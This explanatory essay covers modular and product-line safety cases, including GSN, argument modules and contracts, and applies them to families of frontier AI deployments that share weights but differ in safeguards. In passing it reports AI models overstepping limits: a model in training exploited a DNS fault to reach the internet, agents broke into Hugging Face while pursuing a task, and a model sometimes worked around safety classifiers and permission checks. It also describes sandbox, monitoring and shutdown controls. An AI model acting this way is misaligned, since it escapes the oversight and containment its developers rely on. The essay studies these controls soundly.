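# Modular and product-line safety cases for families of related AI deployments

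## What is a safety case, and what is a family of AI deployments?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in aerospace, car-making, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. A safety case is one type of assurance case, a broader term that also covers arguments for other properties, such as security.

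The company that builds a system usually writes the safety case, and assessors or a certifying authority decide whether to believe it. By definition, the case concerns one system in one setting. This is awkward for a company that sells forty versions of the same product, and increasingly for AI developers, who release one model in many forms. Writing a new argument for every version takes time and money, while copying the old one is quick but may give the wrong argument for the new version. Engineers have developed several techniques that fall between these two approaches.

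### A small argument, written out

Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give an example short enough to set down in full. An engineer has a model of a machine: a map of the states the machine can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. She wants to show that an alarm never leaves the machine stuck in a dangerous state. So she writes a formal rule, G(Alarm ⟹ F(Safe)), where G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point". Then she runs a model checker, a program that searches the map for any path that breaks the rule. Her claim is that in the model a safe state eventually follows every alarm, and she supports it with three smaller claims:

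1. The formal rule has the same meaning as the claim. (Evidence: an expert's opinion.)
2. The model checker found no path that breaks the rule. (Evidence: the checker's output.)
3. If the checker finds no such path, the claim follows. (Evidence: an expert's opinion.)

That argument is complete but small. A full safety case contains hundreds of such steps, and most engineers find them easier to follow in a drawing than in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a standard way to draw them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its symbols. A claim is a *goal*, drawn as a rectangle. The step from the large claim to the three smaller ones ("argue by model checking") is a *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram. A reference to a piece of evidence is a *solution*, drawn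 as a circle. The formal rule is drawn to one side as *context*, because readers need it to interpret the claims.

The notation has two further elements. An *assumption* is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The alarm argument needs to assume that the model matches the machine on the factory floor, because its three claims establish something only about the model. A *justification* gives the author's reason for arguing in a particular way, such as an industry standard that accepts the method. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may never form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

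Under the Club's rules, a context attached to a goal governs the entire argument beneath that goal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide for people who buy and run military equipment, treats "System X is acceptably safe" as a less useful claim than one that adds the operating concept in which the system is safe. The guide also allows an engineer to argue that one system is safe given that a neighbouring system is in a certain configuration. If the setting at the top of an argument changes, somebody therefore has to check every claim below it, though many may still be true.

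A tidy diagram proves nothing by itself. The Club acknowledges this, and the Ministry warns that a badly applied diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, because a reviewer finds it easier to judge what is in the drawing than to notice what is missing. In the alarm argument, for example, the checker's output is the strong part, since the Ministry ranks formal proof as the strongest kind of argument, above statistics, independent review and appeals to staff competence. But two of the three supporting claims rest on somebody's opinion, and if the expert misread the rule, the checker's proof can be correct and still verify the wrong thing.

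### From one product to a family

A *product line* is a set of related products that a company builds from shared parts and varies according to planned rules. Murphy and colleagues' main example is a line of medical devices. Products in a line differ in their *features*. A *configuration* is a permitted choice of features that defines one product. A *feature model* is the set of rules that determines which combinations of features are permitted.

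Suppose a hospital pump comes with or without a battery, and with or without a wireless link, which makes four combinations. If the manufacturer adds the rule that the wireless link requires a battery, three remain. The rule is the feature model, and each remaining combination is a configuration.

The trouble is how fast the number grows. Every independent on/off option doubles the count, because each existing combination now comes in two versions, one with the new option and one without. So n options give

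2 × 2 × … × 2 (n times) = 2ⁿ

configurations. Ten options give 1,024, and twenty give 1,048,576. If a team needed only a week to write each safety case (a generous assumption), ten options would keep it busy for nearly twenty years. Then an engineer would change a shared part, and the team would have to go back over all 1,024.

A feature model reduces the number of possible products, but often leaves too many to write a separate safety case for each. For example, suppose three of the same ten options are access levels, and every product must have exactly one of them. Those three options then allow 3 combinations instead of 8, and the total falls to 3 × 2⁷, or 384.

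2ⁿ is only an upper limit, since a manufacturer doesn't need to argue for products it never sells, and a company with a thousand possible pumps may sell only thirty. But thirty full cases are still expensive, and the company would like to know whether the thirty-first pump is safe before a customer orders it. Murphy and colleagues also complain that the one-by-one approach is wasteful, even for short product lists. Products in a line overlap heavily, so a team that starts each analysis from scratch spends most of its time repeating earlier work.

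### What an AI deployment consists of

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper on the subject by Buhl and colleagues, distinguishes developing an AI system from deploying it. Development means designing, training and fine-tuning the system and applying safeguards. Deployment means releasing it to certain users or using it for certain real-world tasks. Buhl and colleagues note that deployment comes in many types and degrees. A developer can publish a model outright, or keep it on its own servers and sell access.

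Deployment in that sense is an act, but the word can also mean the resulting system, which is an AI model together with its instructions, safeguards, tools, users and operating environment. The model consists of *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The instructions are text that the developer or a business customer places before the user's input. *Safeguards* are measures that limit harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, running a classifier (a separate program that blocks dangerous requests) or monitoring what the model does. Tools let the model act on the world, for example by browsing the web or running code. The users may be anyone with an account or only a short list of vetted professionals. The operating environment is the setting in which the system runs, which can range from a sealed test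 machine to a hospital network.

Changing any one of these gives a different deployment. A family of AI deployments is a set of deployments that share a model but differ in their safeguards, tools, or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose.

The safety argument for a model can change considerably as the model moves from research to wider use, even if the model and the top-level claim stay much the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages in a model's life. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company get access. OpenAI relies mostly on the sandbox and on monitoring in the first stage, when it is least sure how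 the model will behave. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on system-level controls. At each stage, it judges whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which the model uses tools. In product-line terms, this is one rule of a feature model, because it forbids internal deployments that have tools but no monitoring. AI developers already have rules for how their deployments may vary, whether or not they write them down as a feature model.

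The fit is imperfect, however. Murphy and colleagues consider features that a product either has or lacks. An AI deployment's instructions are free text, and the possible fine-tuning datasets have no natural limit, so 2ⁿ can badly understate the number of variants. The parts of a deployment are also harder to separate than a pump and its battery. A model's trained refusals are a safeguard, but they are stored in the weights, so a customer who fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose is altering the same weights that hold the safeguard.

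### How safety cases reached AI

Safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) became a serious research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues identify two founding papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, both of which appeal to the record of safety cases in older industries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and its researchers later published sketches of safety cases, including one based on the claim that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

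Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition, think AI safety cases have lost much of it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. They complain that AI developers tend to start their safety cases after development, when they test a finished model, find nothing alarming and declare it safe to release. They also fault one published sketch for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

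Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the case into pieces, as some AI researchers have proposed doing with a separate "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest phase of training. They argue that the stages of development affect one another, so a case in pieces loses the view of the whole system. If this were true of every division into parts, there would be little point in asking which parts of an argument can be reused. But they also observe that ordinary safety cases contain analyses of components as well as of whole systems, and the GSN standard has a full set of rules for arguments built from modules. Their objection is best read as a demand that someone argue for the connections between the pieces, and it is a good objection when read that way.

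The most prominent recent proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.) OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but for now it treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

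*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure OpenAI proposes. The documentation must cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model and how staff monitor the run. A colleague then writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, each hold a veto. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing all related runs. To identify those runs, it must know which arguments depend on the part that failed, which is difficult.

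The guidelines apply only to reinforcement-learning training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out, and not to internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it said it had introduced. Even a fully rigorous safety case for a training run would not cover the family of deployments that follows, because one run produces one set of weights, which is then deployed to many users with many combinations of tools and safeguards.

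Parts of a safety argument may be reusable for a related system. If the manufacturer in the alarm argument brings out a second machine with one extra component, the third claim, about what an engineer can conclude from the checker's result, needs no new work. The first claim probably still holds, provided that "safe" means the same thing for the new machine. The second claim does not carry over, so the engineer has to run the checker again.

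An AI developer has to do the same sorting with less to guide it. Suppose it has argued that a public chatbot gives amateurs no serious help with writing malicious software, and it now wants to offer the same weights to vetted security firms, with a tool for running code and a more permissive classifier. It can't use the old classifier's test results for the new one. It is less clear whether it can reuse its tests of the bare model, because the weights are identical but a model that can run code can do things it could not do before. Even the top-level claim may need rewriting, because the users are no longer amateurs. The developer has to work out which parts of an argument made for one deployment can be used for another, and what must be shown first.

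## How do deployments of the same AI model differ?

Anthropic and OpenAI already sell families of this kind. Each company gives the public a version of its strongest model that refuses most hacking work, and lets vetted security professionals apply for a less restricted one through a *trusted-access programme*. The two companies don't always produce the less restricted version in the same way, and the method affects how much of a safety argument the versions can share.

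### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable has classifiers for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and Anthropic informs the user. More than 95% of Fable sessions never trigger this fallback, according to Anthropic's early data, and in those sessions Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos.

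Anthropic's announcement uses two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for three configurations. Glasswing partners get the model without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic also planned a biology programme, whose members would get the model without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cyber classifiers still running. It calls this version Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another. If cyber and biology are two on/off switches, they allow four combinations, but Anthropic describes no customer who gets both switched off. The claim "Mythos 5 is acceptably safe" is therefore not yet usable, because it doesn't specify which configuration it covers.

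Fable and Mythos share their weights, but Fable customers also receive answers from a fallback model, Opus 4.8, so Fable's safety depends partly on the safety of a different model. Anthropic's main cyber test left out the fallback by running Fable in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright. In that test, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on the tasks. This is good evidence about the classifiers, but a customer who sent the same requests would get Opus 4.8's attempt at them, so a safety case for Fable would have to cover that attempt too.

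That test also did not include attempts to bypass the classifiers, which Anthropic examined separately. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial trial.

One safeguard applies to every version. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, to detect attacks spread over many requests. A single argument about this policy could cover every deployment in the family.

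Anthropic has since released two more pairs on the same plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again presents one model with two levels of safeguards, but the boundary between the levels has moved. Any member of the public may now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security. These customers get some of the benefit of Mythos without going through a trusted-access programme, because the product limits what they can ask the model to do.

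The newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, dates from 9 November. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program or a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic ran its pre-release safety tests on the model underlying both versions, and that Fable's cyber and biology safeguards are as robust as before and block fewer harmless requests. The family therefore varies both by model, which changes with each release, and by safeguards, which come in several arrangements for each model.

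### GPT-6 Astra and its relatives

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of the launch calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it therefore strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, whether a malicious user requests them or the model takes them unprompted.

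A much-reported test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor, used a configuration that most of its users cannot get. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian account of a Guardian story, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards off. The model extracted an encrypted copy of an administrator's password from a simulated company network in all twelve attempts. Experts cautioned that the public version would not necessarily match this result. OpenAI says that the public release has stricter limits and requires separate verification for cyber functions.

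Amazon (2026), which resells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, describes the two products in Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work. Daybreak Blue is GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary OpenAI model, with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work. Daybreak Red is GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for cybersecurity.

The company did the same for the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, announced a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a version of Astra trained specifically for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI based its safety test for the model partly on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI intended the extra training to add a restraint as well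 as a skill, so the specialist model is not simply the public one with the restrictions removed.

### Three ways to serve a verified user

Suppose a developer has checked that a hospital's security team is genuine and wants its model to help the team more than it would help a stranger. The developer could tell the model this, switch off a safeguard that sits outside the model's weights, or supply different weights.

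Telling the model that the user can be trusted takes the least work, since it needs only one line in the instructions. The weights and classifiers don't change, so the developer can reuse its tests of what the model is capable of and what the classifiers block. But it has to retest what the model refuses, because the line is meant to make the model refuse less and the developer needs to know how much less. Instructions can affect refusals. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, and a line that vouches for the user could plausibly have the opposite effect.

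Anyone can type such a line, so the developer would need evidence that the model responds to the genuine one and ignores imitations. That evidence matters for the public version too, because members of the public are the most likely to try an imitation. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its recent models. Even with a genuine line, a separate classifier will still block the hospital's requests unless somebody has designed it to take the line into account.

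Anthropic switches the safeguard outside the weights. Daybreak Blue seems to work similarly, although Amazon doesn't specify whether all the adjusted safeguards sit outside the weights. Because the weights are identical, the developer can reuse any test of the weights alone. Anthropic does this for alignment, the extent to which a model behaves as its developer intends. It measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and concluded that the level in Fable 5 would be similar because they are the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable for the large majority of sessions, in which no fallback occurs, but less secure when Opus 4.8 takes over mid-task.

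The new evidence has to cover what the missing classifier did. For the public version, the developer argues that the classifier will block attackers who ask for help. For the vetted version, the developer has to argue that the users aren't attackers, that no attacker has taken over one of their accounts, and that it would notice if either changed. Testing the model can't establish these claims. The developer must also check that the remaining classifiers still work without the missing one. For example, a biology customer should not be able to get hacking help by presenting it as laboratory software.

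A developer can reuse the least of its existing safety case when it supplies separate weights, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. It can reuse its argument about how it vets customers, and perhaps its arguments about hosting and monitoring. The monitor may need new tests, though, because its designers may have tuned it to the parent model's behavior. Results on capability, refusals and alignment all come from tests of the old weights, so the developer needs experiments to find out how far they still hold after further training. OpenAI published a separate system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for GPT-6 Cyber.

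With separate weights, the public model doesn't have to be trained to treat verified users differently. If GPT-6 Cyber writes attack code too readily, OpenAI can withdraw or retrain it without changing the weights everyone else uses. If verified users instead use the same model as the public, both groups depend on the same trained refusals.

Where a model runs can matter as much as its version. Amazon says nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs on either Daybreak product. A safety argument that relied on staff reading stored conversations, as Anthropic's might in part, would need to replace that step on such a service.

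### The same model at different stages

Deployments of one model also differ by stage, since OpenAI relies less on its sandboxes once a model leaves research. According to its post of 18 November, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access during research. It restricts what they can do inside sandboxes, adds virtual machines to isolate the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI then tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

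On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "control room" that can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI put this control in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own shutdown mechanism. Every safety case in a family can therefore rely on the same control, and OpenAI need only argue for it once.

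Internal deployment removes much of the isolation. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore monitors these models in real time for leaks and for attempts to bypass security limits.

Risk doesn't rise steadily from research to internal use to public release. An employee is probably more trustworthy than an anonymous customer, but the employee's copy of the model can reach systems that no customer's copy can. The safety argument for internal use therefore has to address different dangers, so it can't simply be a weaker form of the argument for public release.

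Evidence from internal use is still useful before a public release, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI made by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But these findings come from staff use, and the public may use the model quite differently.

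OpenAI's monitoring rules already depend on the combination of stage, model and tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule OpenAI adopted in August covered all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools. Staff must pause the affected activity if an alert suggests a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so applying it to every configuration would be costly.

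A test result can also change what a developer must do during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a system with High capability, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. When Astra reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI needed a safety argument covering the research cluster as well as the product.

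### How system cards deal with variants

A system card that covers two versions of a model has to make clear which version each test concerns. Anthropic does this fairly well for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, it states that the two have identical weights and promises to note in each section which one it evaluated.

| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk assessment, including chemical and biological weapons | Mythos 5.1 |
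| Main cyber capability benchmarks | Mythos 5.1 |
| Search for severe jailbreaks | Fable 5.1 |
| Harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias | Mythos 5.1, with a further test on claude.ai |
| Malicious use of agents | Mythos 5.1 |
| Automated influence campaigns | "Helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1 |
| Alignment audit | Mythos 5.1 |
| General capabilities | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

Most of the safety evidence thus comes from the version that most customers don't use. Because the two versions share weights, Anthropic has a reason to apply many of the results to both, but the results don't all apply in the same way. For example, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Fable may do better than this on requests about hacking, since its classifiers would often intervene. The finding probably applies unchanged to requests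 about self-harm, where the cyber and biology classifiers are irrelevant.

The influence-campaign test is harder to apply to Fable and Mythos because it used a helpful-only model. This is a version from the training process without any safeguards, so it doesn't share the two products' final weights. The model's score fell within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. Any argument that applies this result to either product would have to explain what the later training changed.

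Anthropic is inconsistent about what "Mythos 5.1" means. In the summary, Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in certain domains, but in the introduction it has "no safeguards" and reflects the model's underlying capabilities. The second description can't be literally true, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic most likely means that it tested the model without the outside classifiers. If so, the version it tested may differ from the one verified biologists received at launch, which had only the life-science safeguards relaxed.

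Neither the summary nor the introduction contains separate results for that biologist's configuration or for Claude Security, though every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security. Anthropic may have good reasons to think its other tests cover both, and a safety case would be the place to give those reasons.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. According to findings quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so the card needs a separate verdict on self-improvement for each model. OpenAI also adjusted what both models refuse after it found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Anyone using a jailbreak result in a safety case therefore needs to know whether OpenAI obtained it before or after the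 adjustment.

Simple labelling mistakes also happen. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the first Fable and Mythos pair, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, according to the card's changelog. The changelog also lists the edits Anthropic had to make after it replaced one safeguard, a restriction on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, with a fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic had to rewrite the safeguard's description, delete a footnote about the alignment of models with the old restriction, remove a word that had marked the safeguard as different in nature from the others, and revise a passage on model welfare some five chapters later.

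## How can a safety argument be split into modules that several products share?

Engineers who maintain safety cases have the same problem that Anthropic had with its system card. A change to one component can undermine claims far from that component's own chapter. The engineers' main remedy, which comes from software design, is to divide the argument into modules and control what each module may rely on in the others.

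*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) shows how to split a safety argument into modules in GSN. It deals with integrated modular avionics, in which an aircraft's applications share a set of computers and can move from one to another. Such a system has a great many configurations, and Kelly considers it "infeasibly expensive" to argue for each one when there are more than a few computers and functions. An engineer could instead argue for a single configuration, but then moving any application would require a new safety case, and the aircraft's owner would lose the flexibility it had paid for.

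### What a module's interface contains

An argument module is a self-contained part of a safety case with a stated interface, which lists what an engineer needs to know to connect the module to others. Kelly's interface has seven items, which he fills in for a small module containing the argument that System X is safe because each of its three functions is safe.

| Item in the interface | Entry for System X |
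|---|---|
| Claims that the module supports | System X is acceptably safe |
| Evidence presented in the module | None |
| Context defined in the module | The list of System X's safety-related functions |
| Claims that still need support | Function C is acceptably safe |
| Claims argued in another, named module | Function A is acceptably safe; Function B is acceptably safe; all functions are independent |
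| Evidence presented in another module | None |
| Context defined in another module | None |

The claim about Function C still needs support, but the author does not yet know who will provide it. Unlike the claims about A and B, the claim about independence justifies considering the functions one at a time. If a fault in Function A could disable Function B, three separate arguments might all be correct and still not cover that danger.

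An interface leaves out most of the reasoning inside a module. But Kelly insists that it include all the context and evidence, even items that appear only at the bottom of the argument, because engineers can't check an assumption they don't know about. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the harm hidden assumptions can cause when engineers reuse a component.

Version 3 of the GSN standard allows one module to have several interfaces, each for a different partner, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021). This lets a supplier protect its intellectual property when another company builds its product into a larger system. It is hard to reconcile with Kelly's rule, though, because the customer still needs to know every assumption that could conflict with its own.

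Suppose an engineer now writes the missing module for Function C. To connect it to the module for System X, she does three things:

1. She checks that the claim her module supports matches the claim that needs support.
2. She checks that the context and evidence in the two modules are consistent.
3. She checks that every cross-reference between the modules leads to something that exists.

Matching claims and following cross-references are mostly clerical work. Checking that modules are consistent is much harder, as Kelly admits. In his simplest example, one module's argument holds at operating temperatures of 10–20°C and another's at 20–30°C. Each argument may be sound, but the engineer can't combine them into an argument for one machine. Other conflicts are harder to spot, such as when evidence in one module rests on the assumption that two parts fail independently, but a system diagram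 in another module shows that one depends on the other.

Kelly advises avoiding narrow assumptions where the evidence permits. He compares a module to a mains adaptor, which is useful in more countries if its manufacturer has qualified it for 110 to 250 volts.

### Away goals and contracts

An *away goal* is a claim that one module uses and another supports. It looks like an ordinary goal, with the name of the supporting module at the bottom. In the System X example, the claims about Function B and about independence are both away goals.

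Away goals are easy to write, but they make modules depend on one another by name. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) call them "hard-wired" links in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*. If engineers revise the argument in Module B, they also have to edit Module A so that it points to the right claim, which is the rework that modules were supposed to prevent.

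A *safety case contract* removes the direct link between Module A and Module B. Module A refers to the contract, which identifies the supporting claim and the module that contains it. When the engineers change Module B, they update the contract and leave Module A alone. Kelly wrote his contracts as tables that listed the participating modules, the matching claims, the context and evidence that the engineers had judged consistent, and the cross-references. Fenn and colleagues found it difficult to fit the reasons why a match was valid into a table, so they wrote each contract as a small GSN argument with its own strategies and justifications.

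A contract protects Module A only if the new support establishes the claim Module A relies on. Kelly illustrates this with a safety case for two applications on one aircraft. It has a module for each application, a module for their interactions and a top-level module for the system.

If programmers rewrite one application and it still meets all its obligations, only that application's module needs revision. If the rewritten application also interacts differently with its neighbour, engineers also have to re-examine the module on interactions. If a change to how the computers manage memory lets applications interfere with each other in new ways, all four modules may need work. So engineers have to choose module boundaries by predicting which changes are likely, and no choice of boundaries helps much when a change affects something every module relies on.

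Kelly recommends that a claim shared between modules describe a result and leave out the method. For example, an application's author should rely on the claim that applications can't write to each other's memory, without naming the mechanism that prevents it. Another supplier can then provide a different mechanism without changing the application's argument. He also recommends requiring only the minimum acceptable result, because more suppliers can meet a minimum than an ideal.

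### What the avionics industry hoped to save

Fenn and colleagues wrote on behalf of the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of BAE Systems, AgustaWestland, General Dynamics UK, GE Aviation and Selex. These companies analysed their own costs and found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a modified system depended on the size of the whole system. For many changes, recertification cost about as much as the original certification, or more. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. Cheaper recertification would also let companies make small upgrades as they became ready, rather than saving them up for one large approval.

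The group's process starts with a list of changes the system is likely to need during its life, such as new functions or replacements for obsolete hardware. Engineers use the list to choose module boundaries that should limit how far each change spreads. They then record what each part of the software guarantees and what it depends on. These records are an informal version of assume-guarantee contracts, which computer scientists write in mathematical form.

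Suppose software element A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 holds, and element B provides guarantee G2 if D2 and D3 both hold. If G1 satisfies D2, engineers can link the two elements, but they can't rely on G2 until something else satisfies D1 and D3.

A module about one piece of software often makes no claim about safety. It may establish only that the software delivers certain guarantees, and the engineers build the argument that the system is safe by connecting the modules. A missing dependency is therefore dangerous, because the combined argument can have a gap even when every module is correct. The group's engineers looked for dependencies by hand. They considered this adequate for the level of assurance they needed but thought a riskier system would require a more formal method.

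In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat distinguish two kinds of link. In the design, engineers match one software part's dependency to another part's guarantee, and in the safety case, they match a claim that needs support to a claim that provides it. Engineers should check both kinds of link after a change, because two pieces of software can work together correctly while the argument about them is out of date.

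The UK Ministry of Defence paid for a full-scale trial, in which the group wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of a military aircraft that BAE Systems was developing. The risk was low because the aircraft programme continued with a conventional safety case and did not depend on the trial.

Fenn and colleagues conclude that the modular approach was feasible for this type of computer, but they give no figure for money or time saved. In the trial they built a modular case, which they regarded as the first step. They expected the main savings to come from a later step, incremental certification, for which their process was "still immature". The trial therefore showed that industrial engineers could write a safety case in modules, but not that they could maintain one with less money or time.

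Modules also take extra work at the start, because somebody has to predict the changes and analyse all the dependencies. The group lists five criteria for deciding whether this effort is worthwhile. It expects the greatest benefit for large, complex systems that have predictable changes, reusable parts, an already modular design and suppliers willing to cooperate. A company with a small system may do better to rewrite the safety case after each change.

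Evidence from later work is also thin. Jaradat and colleagues applied the main steps of the process to a system that estimates the fuel level in Scania trucks. They report that the group had refined the process through further large-scale trials, but that it still had no detailed guidance or clear example of how to handle the impact of a change on the safety case. They proposed extensions to fill this gap, which is serious because the process was meant to make changes cheaper.

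Regulators might also not accept a safety argument in parts. Rushby wrote in *Compositional Certification* that no stringent certification regime he knew of endorsed compositional assurance, although some had weak mechanisms for reusable components. To guard against unexpected interactions, regulators examined the whole system and the inside of every component. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

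Kelly anticipated the worry about interactions. He agrees that arguments about components don't add up to a complete safety case, and he gives interactions their own modules. This answers the charge that modular arguments must ignore the whole system, but engineers still have to discover the interactions before they can write about them. Kelly also concedes that how far engineers can reason about parts separately depends on how well the system isolates them.

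### From changes over time to many products at once

The avionics group was mostly thinking of one system that changes over the years, whereas a manufacturer with a product line has many versions at the same time. That manufacturer can still use an idea from Kelly's proposed safety case for modular avionics, which separates arguments that engineers can write "once-for-all" from those that depend on the configuration. For example, the argument that the platform prevents unintended interference between applications should hold for any set of applications, but the argument about how applications intentionally communicate depends on which ones the aircraft carries.

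Kelly hopes to write some modules only once, including an argument that the rules for combining applications are safe. In product-line terms, this is a safety argument about the feature model. If engineers could complete it, they would need to check only that a new aircraft obeyed the rules.

Habli and Kelly (2010), in *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines*, develop this idea into a method for product lines. They begin with the ways in which variation between products can disturb a safety argument. The hospital pump that comes with or without a battery and a wireless link can illustrate all four:

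- **The system and its setting.** A claim about "the pump" means something different if one version has a battery and another doesn't, or if one is for hospital wards and another for ambulances.
- **The hazards and their risks.** A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Only a pump with a wireless link can receive a corrupted command over that link. The acceptable level of risk may vary as well, as it does between civil and military aircraft.
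- **The measures that reduce risk.** One pump may switch to its battery when the mains fails, while another can only sound an alarm.
- **The way engineers build those measures.** Two pumps may both monitor themselves for faults, one with software and the other with a separate circuit.

A safety argument can have alternative branches for two reasons. *Intrinsic variation* exists when an engineer could argue for the same product in more than one way, such as by supporting a claim about its software with either a proof or test results. *Extrinsic variation* comes from differences between the products. If one pump has a software monitor and another has a hardware monitor, the evidence for each pump has to match its monitor.

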